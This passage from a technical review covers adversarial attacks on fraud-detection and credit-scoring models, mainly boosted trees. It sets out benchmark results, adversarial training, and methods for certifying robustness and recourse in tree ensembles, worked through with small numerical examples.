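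XGBoost needs attacks that don't use gradients, and FraudBench includes two. Zeng and colleagues ran the score-based Square Attack on all the datasets and models. The decision-only HopSkipJump attack was slow, so they used it only as a partial cross-check on XGBoost.

| Dataset | XGBoost's PR-AUC under Square Attack | Under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Real card payments | 0.774 | 0.002 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 0.060 (two runs) |
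| Lending Club | 0.179 | 0.185 (one run) |

On the card payments, the model looks strong under Square Attack but no better than a random ranking under HopSkipJump. We can't conclude that Square Attack missed weaknesses that HopSkipJump found unless both attacks had the same budget. Zeng and colleagues give a budget of 0.1 for Square Attack but state none for HopSkipJump, which searches for the smallest change that flips the model's answer and doesn't necessarily stop at a fixed limit. HopSkipJump may therefore have made much larger changes. The close agreement between the attacks on the other two datasets doesn't settle which explanation is right.

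The card figures are also fragile. They rest on about 5,700 payments, a fifth of a tenth of the 284,807, and at a fraud rate of 0.17% only about ten of those are fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.223 across the three runs behind the 0.774. To choose between models on this evidence, a bank would need far more fraud cases and a stated budget for both attacks.

The protocol can also change which model ranks best. Under the unconstrained Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network does best (0.109) and XGBoost worst (0.037). After filtering, the two swap places, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the neural network at 0.432. The neural network scores almost the same without any attack (0.433), so filtering has removed nearly all of the attack's effect and the second ranking mostly reflects ordinary performance. A bank can't use either ranking to judge which model would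 hold up best against a fraudster who submits valid records. FraudBench has no such result for XGBoost, because the protocols that enforce constraints rely on the gradient-based attack. This is a serious gap for banks because many of them use boosted trees.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

Adversarial training is the standard defence, but its reported benefits depend on which attack the tester uses afterwards. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, the September 2026 study, tested this by pairing every training attack with every test attack. It used nearly 400,000 peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club and let the attacks change only six fields that an applicant might manipulate, including income, debt-to-income ratio and loan purpose.

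The study's FGSM attack takes a single step of fixed size along the gradient. DeepFool also uses the gradient, but searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their highest or lowest values without using the model. The table gives the AUC for the transformer, a neural network that was the most accurate of the three models on unaltered loans.

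| Altered records in training | Test: unaltered | Test: FGSM | Test: DeepFool | Test: salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| A mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM helped a great deal against FGSM and a fair amount against DeepFool, but not against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on that noise didn't help against the gradient attacks. A fourth attack, PGD, which takes many small gradient steps, gave nearly the same results as FGSM. Training on the mixture gave the most balanced protection, and the general pattern held on loans from a second platform, Prosper.

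After training on FGSM, the model in the table ranks attacked loans better (0.980) than unaltered ones (0.901), which is suspicious because an attack shouldn't make loans easier to rank. According to the study, FGSM shifts fields by a fixed amount, and the model partly learns to recognise the shift. The detailed results support this explanation. The model correctly classifies the same share of repaid loans with and without FGSM, which suggests that the attack altered only the loans that defaulted. In that case, any sign of tampering identifies a loan as a default. Real applicants don't all exaggerate by the same amount, and some who exaggerate go on to repay, so a lender shouldn't expect this gain in practice. The study attributes the smaller gain from DeepFool training to a real hardening of the decision boundary.

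The baseline is also surprisingly high, given that Simonetto and colleagues report AUCs of 0.71 to 0.72 for five neural networks and XGBoost on loans from the same lender. They warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain information that reveals the outcome. The peer-to-peer study removed the issue date to prevent this, and differences in loan selection could explain part of the gap. But if a remaining field reveals the outcome, the study's models would probably look more robust than they are. The differences between rows of the table are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

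FraudBench also found that adversarial training was the best defence it tested for the neural network on the three datasets with constraints. On Lending Club, with constraints enforced and fields frozen, adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 without any attack. The training and test attacks were again of the same type. Clipping numerical values more than three standard deviations from the average gave no reliable benefit.

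The study of peer-to-peer loans found little or no loss of performance on unaltered records. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), a workshop paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reports a somewhat larger loss of up to 7% when there was no attack, but its method prevented drops of about 30% under moderate attacks.

TabularBench (August 2024) shows that the training can also fail badly. Simonetto and colleagues tested more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, using an attack that combines gradients with random search and produces only inputs that satisfy the data's rules. The table shows the percentage of defaulted Lending Club loans that five types of network caught.

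| Network | Ordinary training: no attack | Under attack | Adversarial training: no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The five ordinary networks are within about three percentage points of each other without an attack, but under attack the share of defaults they catch ranges from none to more than half. Adversarial training greatly improves TabTransformer and RLN, barely helps VIME, and makes STG and the remaining network much worse.

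Simonetto and colleagues also compared attacks that obey the rules of the data with attacks that ignore them. For networks with ordinary training, robustness to one kind did not predict robustness to the other. TabularBench includes no attacks on tree models, so it can't fill the gap FraudBench leaves for XGBoost.

### Tests on bank fraud detectors

Public datasets don't capture much of what a bank's detector does, such as comparing each payment with the customer's past spending, but a few researchers have had access to bank data. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool that disguises fraudulent payments to avoid detection and tested it on data from one of Italy's largest banks. They confirmed that such attacks were feasible and measured the effort required.

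*AdvBench*, a master's thesis (Biarese, 2023), goes further in comparing attacks. It simulated eight weeks of fraud against five detectors, each retrained every two weeks on the latest transactions. Nine attacks set the amounts and times of the fraudulent transfers. In the setting hardest for the attacker, the attacker had only about six weeks of the victims' past transactions, had to build a stand-in detector from other data, and submitted only the transfers it passed.

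On average across three strategies, from cautious to greedy, the best attack against XGBoost stole about 41 times as much as the worst. With the cautious strategy, the best attack stole €2.29 million and the worst about €50,000. A tester who chose the worst attack would have concluded that the detector was fairly safe.

The choice of measure mattered as much. The gradient-based attacks stole the least money but had the highest evasion rates, the share of submitted transfers that the detector accepted. Their rate against XGBoost was always above 90%. These attacks used a neural network as a stand-in for the detector, while the others used XGBoost. According to Biarese, the neural network flagged honest payments more than 13 times as often as XGBoost, so it held back many transfers that the real detector might have accepted. The few that were submitted were very likely to get through. Evasion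 rates therefore favour a cautious attacker, while a bank presumably cares more about how much money is stolen.

In this setting, losses reached about €3.8 million with each of the two tree models, XGBoost and the random forest, compared with less than €1 million for logistic regression and the support vector machine and at most about €233,000 for the neural network. This is one simulation on artificially extended data, and a detector can cut losses by blocking more honest payments. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that tree models are safer because gradient attacks can't run on them.

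Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few published attacks on fraud detectors and noted that confidentiality prevents researchers from sharing results. Banks may well run such tests internally, but outsiders can't compare the results.

### What to report together

Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five figures together: PR-AUC without an attack, PR-AUC under attack, the share of altered records that are feasible, the number of feasible flips, and the share of flips that are feasible. Their results show why one figure isn't enough. On the real card payments, the gradient-based attack lowered the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 but flipped no answers, because none of the changed scores crossed the cut-off. On Lending Club, PR-AUC under attack is 0.105 in three of the four protocols, while the number of feasible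 flips ranges from 3.7 to 2,832.3. When a fifth of loans default, 0.105 is about as low as PR-AUC can go, so it can't reflect any further damage.

To act on such a test, a bank would also need the recall and the number of false alarms at the cut-off it uses, before and after the attack, because PR-AUC averages over all possible cut-offs. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, DeepFool reduced the undefended transformer's accuracy only from 82.4% to 77.4%, but its recall on defaults fell from 75.9% to 50.5%. For fraud, the bank should also include the money lost.

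The report should also state the budget, the fields the attack could change, the number of attempts per record and the number of fraudulent records in the test. When there are only ten frauds, as in FraudBench's card data, each one the model misses lowers recall by ten percentage points.

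## Computing guarantees for tree models

For tree models, an algorithm can determine whether any attack would succeed, which a failed attack can't show. The score is constant between thresholds, so one check covers every record in the region between them. A single tree has few regions, so checking them all is quick. Hundreds of trees can have far more regions than a computer could check one by one, so most of the methods below rule out many at once.

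### One tree

The records that reach a given leaf form a box, with one range per feature and no limit on features the tree doesn't test on the way to that leaf. To find a record's r* for a single tree, Chen and colleagues measure its distance to every box whose leaf gives a different answer. The shortest of these distances is r*.

*Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) gives an example of a tree with two features and three leaves. The tree outputs +1 if the second feature is above 10. Otherwise, it outputs +1 if the first feature is at most 5 and −1 if it is above 5. The record (6, 8) therefore gets −1. Lowering its first feature by 1 moves it into one +1 box, and raising its second feature by slightly more than 2 moves it into the other, so r* is 1.

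In general, if a box covers the range from $l_j$ to $r_j$ in feature $j$, the record has to move in that feature by

$$e_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } l_j < x_j \le r_j,\\ x_j - r_j & \text{if } x_j > r_j,\\ l_j - x_j & \text{if } x_j \le l_j. \end{cases}$$

The distance to the box is the largest $e_j$, and r* is the smallest such distance over all leaves with a different answer. The computing time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. The same method works for other ways of measuring change, because the nearest point in a box is nearest in each feature separately. To measure total cost, for example, the tester adds up the costs of the individual moves instead of taking the largest move.

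### Several trees

An ensemble is harder to certify than a single tree because all its trees take the same record as input. The following model scores payments on two features, the amount and the age of the account, both scaled from 0 to 1. It flags a payment as possible fraud if the sum of its trees' outputs is positive.

| Tree | Condition | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount up to 0.5 | −0.3 |
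| 1 | Amount above 0.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | Account age up to 0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 | Account age above 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 3 | Amount up to 0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Amount above 0.8 | −0.5 |

A payment with amount 0.65 from an account of age 0.2 scores 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.1, so the model flags it. A fraudster wants to lower the sum to zero or below.

The fastest way to get a guarantee is to add up the lowest leaf value that each tree could return within the budget. If the sum is still positive, no allowed change can unflag the payment. With a budget of 0.15 per field, the lowest values are −0.3, +0.7 and +0.4, which sum to +0.8. With any larger budget, tree 3 could also return −0.5, and the sum drops to −0.1, so the method certifies the payment only up to 0.15. But no payment can produce that sum of −0.1, because the −0.3 requires an amount of at most 0.5 and the −0.5 requires an amount above 0.8.

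To exclude such impossible combinations, Chen and colleagues build a graph with one point for every leaf reachable within the budget. They connect two leaves if their boxes overlap, which never happens for two leaves of the same tree. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds exactly to a combination of leaves that a single record can reach.

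Although a clique is defined only by overlaps between pairs of boxes, all its boxes share a common region because each box consists of one interval per feature. When several intervals overlap in pairs, all the others extend past the starting point of the one that starts furthest to the right, so the values just after that point lie in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a record that lies in all the boxes.

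In the example, eight combinations of leaves are conceivable and six are reachable:

| Amount | Account age up to 0.5 | Account age above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Above 0.5 and up to 0.8 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Above 0.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

Only two of the six unflag the payment. Both require raising the account age above 0.5, a change of slightly more than 0.30, and changing the amount by about 0.15. Measured by the largest single change, r* is 0.30, twice what the fast method could certify. A budget of exactly 0.30 is still safe because an account age of exactly 0.5 belongs to the lower leaf.

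Chen and colleagues' algorithms also work when the limits differ from field to field. A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount but can't change the account's age, so the bank can fix the age at 0.2 and let the amount take any value. Every total in the middle column is positive, so the model flags the payment whatever the amount. This is a stronger guarantee than any budget on both fields could give. Adding up the lowest leaves would still give −0.1, which doesn't prove that the model always flags the payment.

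### How hard the exact answer is

Chen and colleagues report that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that finding r* for a tree ensemble is NP-complete in general. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model unless P = NP, which is widely doubted, though individual cases can still be easy. NP-completeness also makes attacks easier to check than certificates. An auditor can confirm an attack by running the altered record through the model, but may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that no attack exists.

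Chen and colleagues give a more precise limit. Exact verification takes

$$\min\{O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

time, where $K$ is the number of trees, $n$ is the largest number of leaves in any tree and $d$ is the number of features. The O means that constant factors are left out. The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf per tree. The second is a limit on how many maximal cliques boxes in $d$ dimensions can form.

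For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the first term is about $10^{150}$. With two features, the second term is 6,400², or about 41 million, which is manageable. With 30 features, it is about $10^{114}$. Only the fields the attacker can change count as features here, because once the tester fixes the other fields, every remaining box contains their values, and whether two boxes overlap depends only on the mutable fields. A bank that can show that only two or three numerical fields are mutable may therefore be able to get exact answers for a large model. This wouldn't help much with the HomeCredit attacker described earlier, who could change 28 of 33 fields.

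Some types of tree model are easy to certify however many features they have. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) lists single trees and boosted stumps, which are trees with only one split, among the cases with polynomial-time solutions. The payment model above consists of stumps. Trees 1 and 3 depend only on the amount and tree 2 only on the age, so a tester can find the lowest total for each feature separately and add the results. This doesn't work if a tree tests two features on the way to a leaf.

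For other ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues proposed a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables that are either 0 or 1 represent which leaf each tree returns, and the constraints require that a single record reaches all of these leaves and receives a different answer from the original record. A general-purpose solver then searches for the smallest change to the original record that meets these constraints. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially.

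### Trading exactness for speed

Chen and colleagues' multi-level method starts with the sum of the lowest leaves as its bound. It then divides the trees into small groups, finds the reachable combinations of leaves within each group, and treats each combination as a leaf of one larger tree. The sum of these larger trees' lowest values is a tighter bound. The method can then merge the groups in the same way. The bound becomes exact once one group is left, but the tester can stop after any level and still have a valid bound.

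In the payment example, merging trees 1 and 3 removes the impossible pair of −0.3 and −0.5. The lowest total for the merged pair is then +0.1, and adding tree 2's +0.7 gives +0.8, which is enough to certify the full 0.30. Merging trees 1 and 2 first does not improve the bound, because they test different features and all their leaves overlap. The bound after a few levels can therefore depend on how the method groups the trees.

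The table shows results for ordinary boosted trees, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The radii and times are averages per record. For the last two datasets, Chen and colleagues ran the exact solver on only 50 records because it was slow.

| Dataset | Trees (maximum depth) | Features | Exact r* | Time | Multi-level bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 (5) | 8 | 0.049 | 0.06 s | 0.042 | 0.02 s |
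| ijcnn1 | 60 (8) | 22 | 0.030 | 4.6 s | 0.026 | 0.1 s |
| Webspam | 100 (8) | 254 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| Covertype | 80 (8) | 54 | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 (8) | 28 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

The bound is between 66% and 87% of the exact radius in these cases, and on HIGGS it is more than 3,000 times faster to compute. FraudBench's Lending Club test set has about 26,800 loans. If each loan took as long as a HIGGS record, one processor would need about three and a half years to compute the exact radii and less than ten hours to compute the bounds. The time for each bound includes ten checks at different budgets, to find the largest budget that the method can certify. Certified accuracy at one budget needs only one check per record.

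Chen and colleagues tried letting the solver's 0-or-1 variables take fractional values as a shortcut, but this performed much worse. On HIGGS, it still took 50 minutes per record and certified a radius of only 0.00035, about an eighth of the true radius.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in the multi-level method. Each level takes exponentially longer than the one before, so the method often stalls after a few levels, and much of the merging doesn't improve the bound. The paper's algorithm, Veritas, chooses leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the leaves chosen so far to the best value each remaining tree could still return from a leaf that overlaps with them. It then extends the combination with the best total.

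For the same payment, with the age fixed and the amount free, the lower bound on the total is −0.1 before Veritas chooses any leaf. If it chooses the −0.3 leaf of tree 1, tree 3 can return only +0.4, so the total is +0.8. If it chooses the +1.0 leaf, the total is at least +1.2. Both totals are positive, so the search can stop after one step.

Veritas also runs a less cautious version of the search that reaches complete combinations sooner. These provide actual altered records, so the tester gets both upper and lower limits on the model's score. In a test on 50 trees for recognising handwritten digits, with ten seconds per check, Veritas proved its radius optimal in 99% of cases. On 8,640 randomly generated problems from four other datasets, with up to 500 trees and 30 seconds per problem, it found the exact answer three to five times as often as the multi-level method.

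### Attackers with a total budget

Calzavara and colleagues use rewriting rules to describe an attacker with a fixed amount to spend. A rule

$$[a,b] \xrightarrow{\;f\;}_{k} [\delta_l,\delta_u]$$

means that, if feature $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the attacker can add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$ to it at a cost of $k$. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until a total budget runs out.

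Suppose the attacker of the three-leaf tree has a budget of 10. One rule lowers the first feature by up to 1 for a cost of 5, as long as that feature is between 0 and 10. The other raises the second feature by up to 1 for a cost of 4, as long as that feature is between 5 and 10. The attacker can change the answer for the record (6, 8) by using the first rule once. Using the second rule alone would exceed the budget, because getting the second feature past 10 would take three steps and cost 12. The record (5, 11) is safe at any budget because its second feature is outside the second rule's range, so it stays at 11 and the answer stays +1.

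Calzavara and colleagues turn the attacker and the model into a computer program and analyse it by abstract interpretation. This technique covers all possible runs of a program at once by tracking limits on its variables instead of exact values. For the record (6, 8), if the attacker uses the two rules $c_1$ and $c_2$ times, the analysis derives that

$$5c_1 + 4c_2 \le 10, \qquad x_1' \ge 6 - c_1, \qquad x_2' \le 8 + c_2.$$

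The second feature therefore can't exceed 10, but the first can fall to 5, so the tool reports that an attack may exist. The analysis never misses an attack, but it can raise a false alarm when its limits are too loose.

False alarms were rare in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments on single decision trees, totalling nine across three datasets with up to six budgets each. On one dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the largest budget raised the error rate from 14% to 18%. The tool took 46 minutes on this test, against 2.4 hours for a method that lists all the attacks that matter. On a dataset of house prices, it took about six minutes instead of almost four hours. The researchers set the rules and costs themselves and say that a real application would need domain experts.

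They tested the method on single trees, logistic regression and small neural networks, and left ensembles to future work. Ensembles are harder to certify under a total budget. Suppose that in the payment model the changes to both fields may add up to at most 0.40. An account age above 0.5 requires a change of just over 0.30, and an amount of 0.5 requires a change of 0.15, so the attacker can make either change but not both. Checking each leaf against the budget separately would allow both and wrongly suggest that an attack exists. A tight guarantee requires checking the total change needed for the whole combination of leaves.

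### Categories and linked fields

The small budget in FraudBench probably kept the attacker from switching between categories stored as 0-or-1 columns, and certificates for trees can also fail to cover such switches. Devos and colleagues note that a tree can split such a column at 0.5, so a budget below 0.5 per column is too small to change the category. A certificate for ε = 0.05 therefore gives no guarantee against a fraudster who switches devices.

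The tester can fix this by letting the columns of every mutable category take any value from 0 to 1. The certificate then covers all real switches, but it also covers impossible records, such as a payment from two devices at once, so some safe payments will fail the test. Veritas can enforce the rule that exactly one category applies. If few categories are mutable, the tester can also run a separate check for each value.

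The argument about pairs of intervals doesn't work for trees that split categories into groups directly. One leaf might accept phones and tablets, another tablets and laptops, and a third phones and laptops. Each pair of leaves overlaps, but no device belongs to all three. The graph may then contain cliques that no record can reach. Its certificates are still valid because the graph includes all the reachable combinations, but the r* it gives may be too small.

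A certificate that ignores the link between two fields, such as a loan amount and its instalment, is still valid if the tester gives both a wide enough range. Holding a field constant when it depends on a mutable one is more dangerous. Suppose the lender in the earlier instalment example certifies loan amounts from $17,000 down to $15,000 while holding the instalment at $549. An application for $15,000 has an instalment of about $484, so it lies outside the certified box. The certificate is mathematically correct but covers none of the smaller loans the applicant could request. To avoid this, the lender must include every value a linked field could take, even if the applicant can't edit that field directly.

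A more exact method would build the link into the search. Veritas can handle constraints if it can check, for each partial combination of leaves, whether any allowed record remains. This check is easy for limits on single fields, but Devos and colleagues note that in general it is a logical satisfiability problem, which can itself be hard. Calzavara and colleagues allow the attacker, in principle, to be any program, including one that recalculates the instalment. Their analysis works best with linear relationships, such as an instalment that is a fixed multiple of the loan amount when the rate and term don't change. Their experiments used only rules that change one field at a time.

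### Questions about the whole model

The guarantees so far each concern one record, but Veritas can also search for the highest or lowest score among all records that meet given conditions. A lender could use it to find the highest score its model gives any applicant with a verified income below $20,000. Veritas can also compare two records. Devos and colleagues give the example of an insurer that wants to know how far apart the scores of two middle-aged women can be if the women differ in only one attribute. Such searches are usually harder than checking one record, because a small budget around a single record rules out most of the leaves.

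Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search whole models for a different kind of fault. A glitch is a place where the score jumps up and back down, or down and back up, as one feature increases over a short range. For example, a model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. If $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ are three such records in increasing order, the magnitude of the glitch is

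$$\frac{\min\{|F(x)-F(x^-)|,\; |F(x)-F(x^+)|\}}{|x^+ - x^-|},$$

so larger jumps over shorter distances count as worse. The payment model has one with a magnitude of about 3. For accounts older than 0.5, it flags medium amounts but neither small nor large ones. A fraudster with an old account could get past it by stealing more. A robustness test around a payment that the model doesn't flag might never reveal this.

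Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Their tool uses integer programs and logic solvers. In most cases it could handle models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features within a limit of about an hour and a half. That limit is for searching a whole model, while the 68 minutes that Chen and colleagues needed was for a single record, so the two times aren't comparable.

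Their paper also gives a reason not to treat every missing certificate as a fault. Using Chen and colleagues' tool on 2,200 test records from ijcnn1, they found 258 where a small change could alter the model's answer. For 35 of these, training records in the same small neighbourhood had different labels, so a change of answer was to be expected. For 137, all the nearby training records had the same label, and the other 86 had too few nearby records to tell.

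### Certifying that a change will work

A robustness certificate for a rejected application shows that the model rejects every allowed version of it, while a recourse certificate shows that the model approves at least one version the applicant could realistically achieve. Both cannot hold for the same set of changes, so a lender has to seek them for different sets.

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026, preprint) presents a fast way to compute recourse certificates for tree ensembles. The method goes through the trees in order, commits the applicant to a part of each tree that is still affordable, and adds the lowest value the applicant could get there. If the final sum is positive, the model will approve the applicant after a specific affordable change.

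In the toy credit model, the declined applicant scored −0.9. Suppose the applicant can make changes that total at most 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. Raising income to just over $86,000 uses slightly more than 0.05 and makes tree 1 return +0.9. The remaining change of less than 0.01 isn't enough to lower the loan to $15,000, so tree 2 still returns −0.3. The sum is +0.6, so the model would approve the applicant after that raise.

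Adding up the worst leaf of each tree works as a quick test of robustness, but it is useless here. Leaving the application unchanged is always within the budget, so the worst option within the budget can never score higher than the current rejected application.

CERBO can miss recourse that exists, because an early commitment may use up the budget or rule out better combinations. Hossain and colleagues used an exact solver to check 35,009 rejected people in four datasets, two of them about credit. On the models they had trained to offer recourse, 79% of these people had a change within the budget that would work. A heuristic search found one for 77%, while CERBO's certificates covered 57%. CERBO's main purpose is to measure recourse during training, and because of this gap Hossain and colleagues don't recommend it as a replacement for search.

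The certifier usually took one or two milliseconds per person on the researchers' own 100-tree models, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 seconds for the exact solver. On ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models with up to 1,000 trees, it took a median of 7.8 milliseconds, and every certificate held when the researchers ran the changed record through the original software. But it could certify recourse for at most 23% of the people these ordinary models rejected. These times don't indicate how long a robustness certificate would take, because that requires proving that no change would alter the decision, while certifying recourse requires finding only one that would.

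The guarantees require that the applicant can change each field independently and that the total cost is the sum of the costs of each change. Hossain and colleagues say that handling changes to groups of category columns, or changes to one field that cause changes in others, would require extending the method. Impossible records matter more here than for robustness, because a promise to approve an applicant is worthless if no real application can satisfy its conditions. A recourse certificate also does not distinguish real improvement from gaming.

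### When the solver runs out of time

Exact solvers usually work under a time limit and will not finish on some records. These records count as uncertified, even if the solver has found no attack. Suppose a bank tests 1,000 records that its model classifies correctly. The solver certifies 800, finds attacks on 120 and runs out of time on 80. Certified accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is between 80% and 88%. The bank would overstate certified accuracy if it counted the timeouts as safe, which would give 88%, or left them out of the total, which would give 87%.

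The same caution applies to recourse. The exact check reached its 20-second limit for one of the 35,009 people, and Hossain and colleagues counted that person as having no recourse. In both recourse and robustness tests, a timeout means that the tester hasn't proved the claim. Using the phrase "no successful change found" for both would be a mistake, because it counts against a recourse certificate but could look like support for a robustness certificate.

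A run that times out can still produce a certificate. Veritas and the multi-level method keep a valid bound as they run, and the certificate is complete if that bound rules out a change in the model's decision. When stopped early, many integer-program solvers report both the smallest successful attack found so far and a proven lower limit on the size of any successful attack. Only the lower limit can support a certificate. A tester who reported the size of the smallest attack found as r* would be claiming more robustness than had been proven.

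Certified accuracy depends partly on computing power. A bank that doubles the time limit for verification may certify more records without changing its model. A fair comparison of two models therefore uses the same method, time limit and hardware for both.

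## Training tree models so that they can be certified

A bank that can certify few of its records may need a different model rather than a better verifier. Ordinary training ignores how far records lie from the model's thresholds, so it tends to produce models in which a small change to a record can alter the prediction. Some alternative training methods make predictions harder to alter, while others restrict the model so that certificates are quick to compute.

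### Why ordinary training gives small radii

To grow a tree, the training algorithm tries thresholds between neighbouring values of each feature and keeps the split that best separates the labels. The score used to choose the split doesn't depend on how close the threshold is to the data points. If 50,000 applicants had incomes spread evenly between $20,000 and $200,000, a threshold halfway between two neighbouring incomes would be less than $2 from each. An ensemble repeats this over hundreds of trees, so a small change to several fields can cross many thresholds at once.

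The small radius is sometimes avoidable. Andriushchenko and Hein plot an ordinary and a robust model trained on the same two-feature data. Both classify every training record correctly, but the ordinary model's boundary runs very close to some records, while the robust model's stays well away from them. However, robustness can reduce accuracy when records with different labels lie close together.

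### Choosing each split by its worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, score each split as if an attacker had already moved the training records. For feature $j$ and threshold $\eta$, they look for

$$\max_{j,\eta}\; \min_{\mathcal{I}'}\; S(j,\eta,\mathcal{I}'),$$

where $S$ is the usual score and $\mathcal{I}'$ is any version of the training records in which each value has moved by at most ε. They illustrate this with ten records and two possible splits. The first split classifies eight records correctly, but all ten are within ε of its threshold, so an attacker could make all ten wrong. The second classifies seven correctly whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training picks the first split and robust training the second. If the budget for a field is very large, almost every record is within reach of every threshold, and the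 algorithm has little reason to use that field at all. The result is then close to hiding the field.

Only records within ε of a split's threshold can change sides, but 40 such records allow about a trillion arrangements. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore score each split under only four: no records move, all records within ε go left, all of them go right, or all of them switch sides. They use the lowest of the four scores.

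These four arrangements can miss the worst case. Suppose a split predicts default for stated incomes up to $80,000 and repayment above that, and applicants can shift their stated income by $4,000. Four borrowers are close enough to cross the threshold, and on each side one defaulted and one repaid. The split gets two of them wrong in each of the four arrangements. But if the defaulter below the threshold moves above it and the borrower above it who repaid moves below, the split gets all four wrong. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) criticise the method in *TREANT* because its estimate is not an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do.

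Good borrowers have no reason to understate their income. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents GROOT, an algorithm that lets the user choose whether an attacker can move all records or only those of one class. If only defaulters misreport their income, the split above misclassifies three of the four borrowers. GROOT directly calculates how many records an attacker would put on each side of a split to leave the labels as mixed as possible, so it doesn't need the four-case shortcut.

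Chen and colleagues built their method into XGBoost and used an exact solver to find the average r* on several datasets. Features range from 0 to 1, and accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: robust | Average r*: ordinary | Average r*: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4 | 97.8 | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3 | 78.6 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| cod-rna (genetics) | 96.5 | 88.0 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
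| ijcnn1 | 98.0 | 95.9 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8 | 99.7 | 0.064 | 0.315 |

On the digits, the radius grows nearly fivefold with almost no loss of accuracy, probably because most pixels are close to black or white, which leaves a wide gap for the threshold. On cod-rna, the radius grows by about 60%, but the error rate more than triples. None of the datasets is financial, but I expect credit data to behave more like cod-rna than like the digits, because incomes and loan amounts vary continuously.

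Training a tree model with robust splits does not certify it, so someone still has to run a verifier on the finished model. In their verification study, Chen and colleagues ran one on a 200-tree digit classifier trained this way and certified 78% of the test images at ε = 0.2.

### Boosting that minimises the bound

Andriushchenko and Hein train directly on the fast bound described earlier, which adds up each tree's worst value within the budget. For a record $x$ with label $y$ (+1 or −1), it is

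$$\tilde G(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

They choose the next tree $f$ to minimise

$$\sum_i L\Big(\tilde G(x_i,y_i) + \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y_i f(x_i+\delta)\Big), \qquad L(m) = e^{-m}.$$

The loss $L$ is large when the worst-case total is low. Its sum over the training records is never smaller than the true loss under attack, so reducing the sum limits the loss that any attacker within the budget can cause on those records.

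Suppose a fraudulent payment has an amount of 0.55 and an account age of 0.2, and an attacker can change each field by up to 0.10. The existing trees give the payment a total score of 0.9, or 0.4 in the worst case. One candidate tree adds 0.6 if the amount is above 0.5 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. Another adds 0.3 if the account age is at most 0.5 and subtracts 0.3 otherwise.

| Candidate | Ordinary total | Ordinary loss | Worst-case total | Robust loss |
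|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split on amount | 1.5 | 0.22 | −0.2 | 1.22 |
| Split on account age | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Based on this payment alone, ordinary boosting would split on the amount, but the fraudster can get below that threshold. Robust boosting would split on the account age, where the fraudster cannot cross the threshold. The algorithm adds up the losses over all training records before it chooses a split. If several thresholds give the same loss, it takes the middle one, which leaves more room on both sides.

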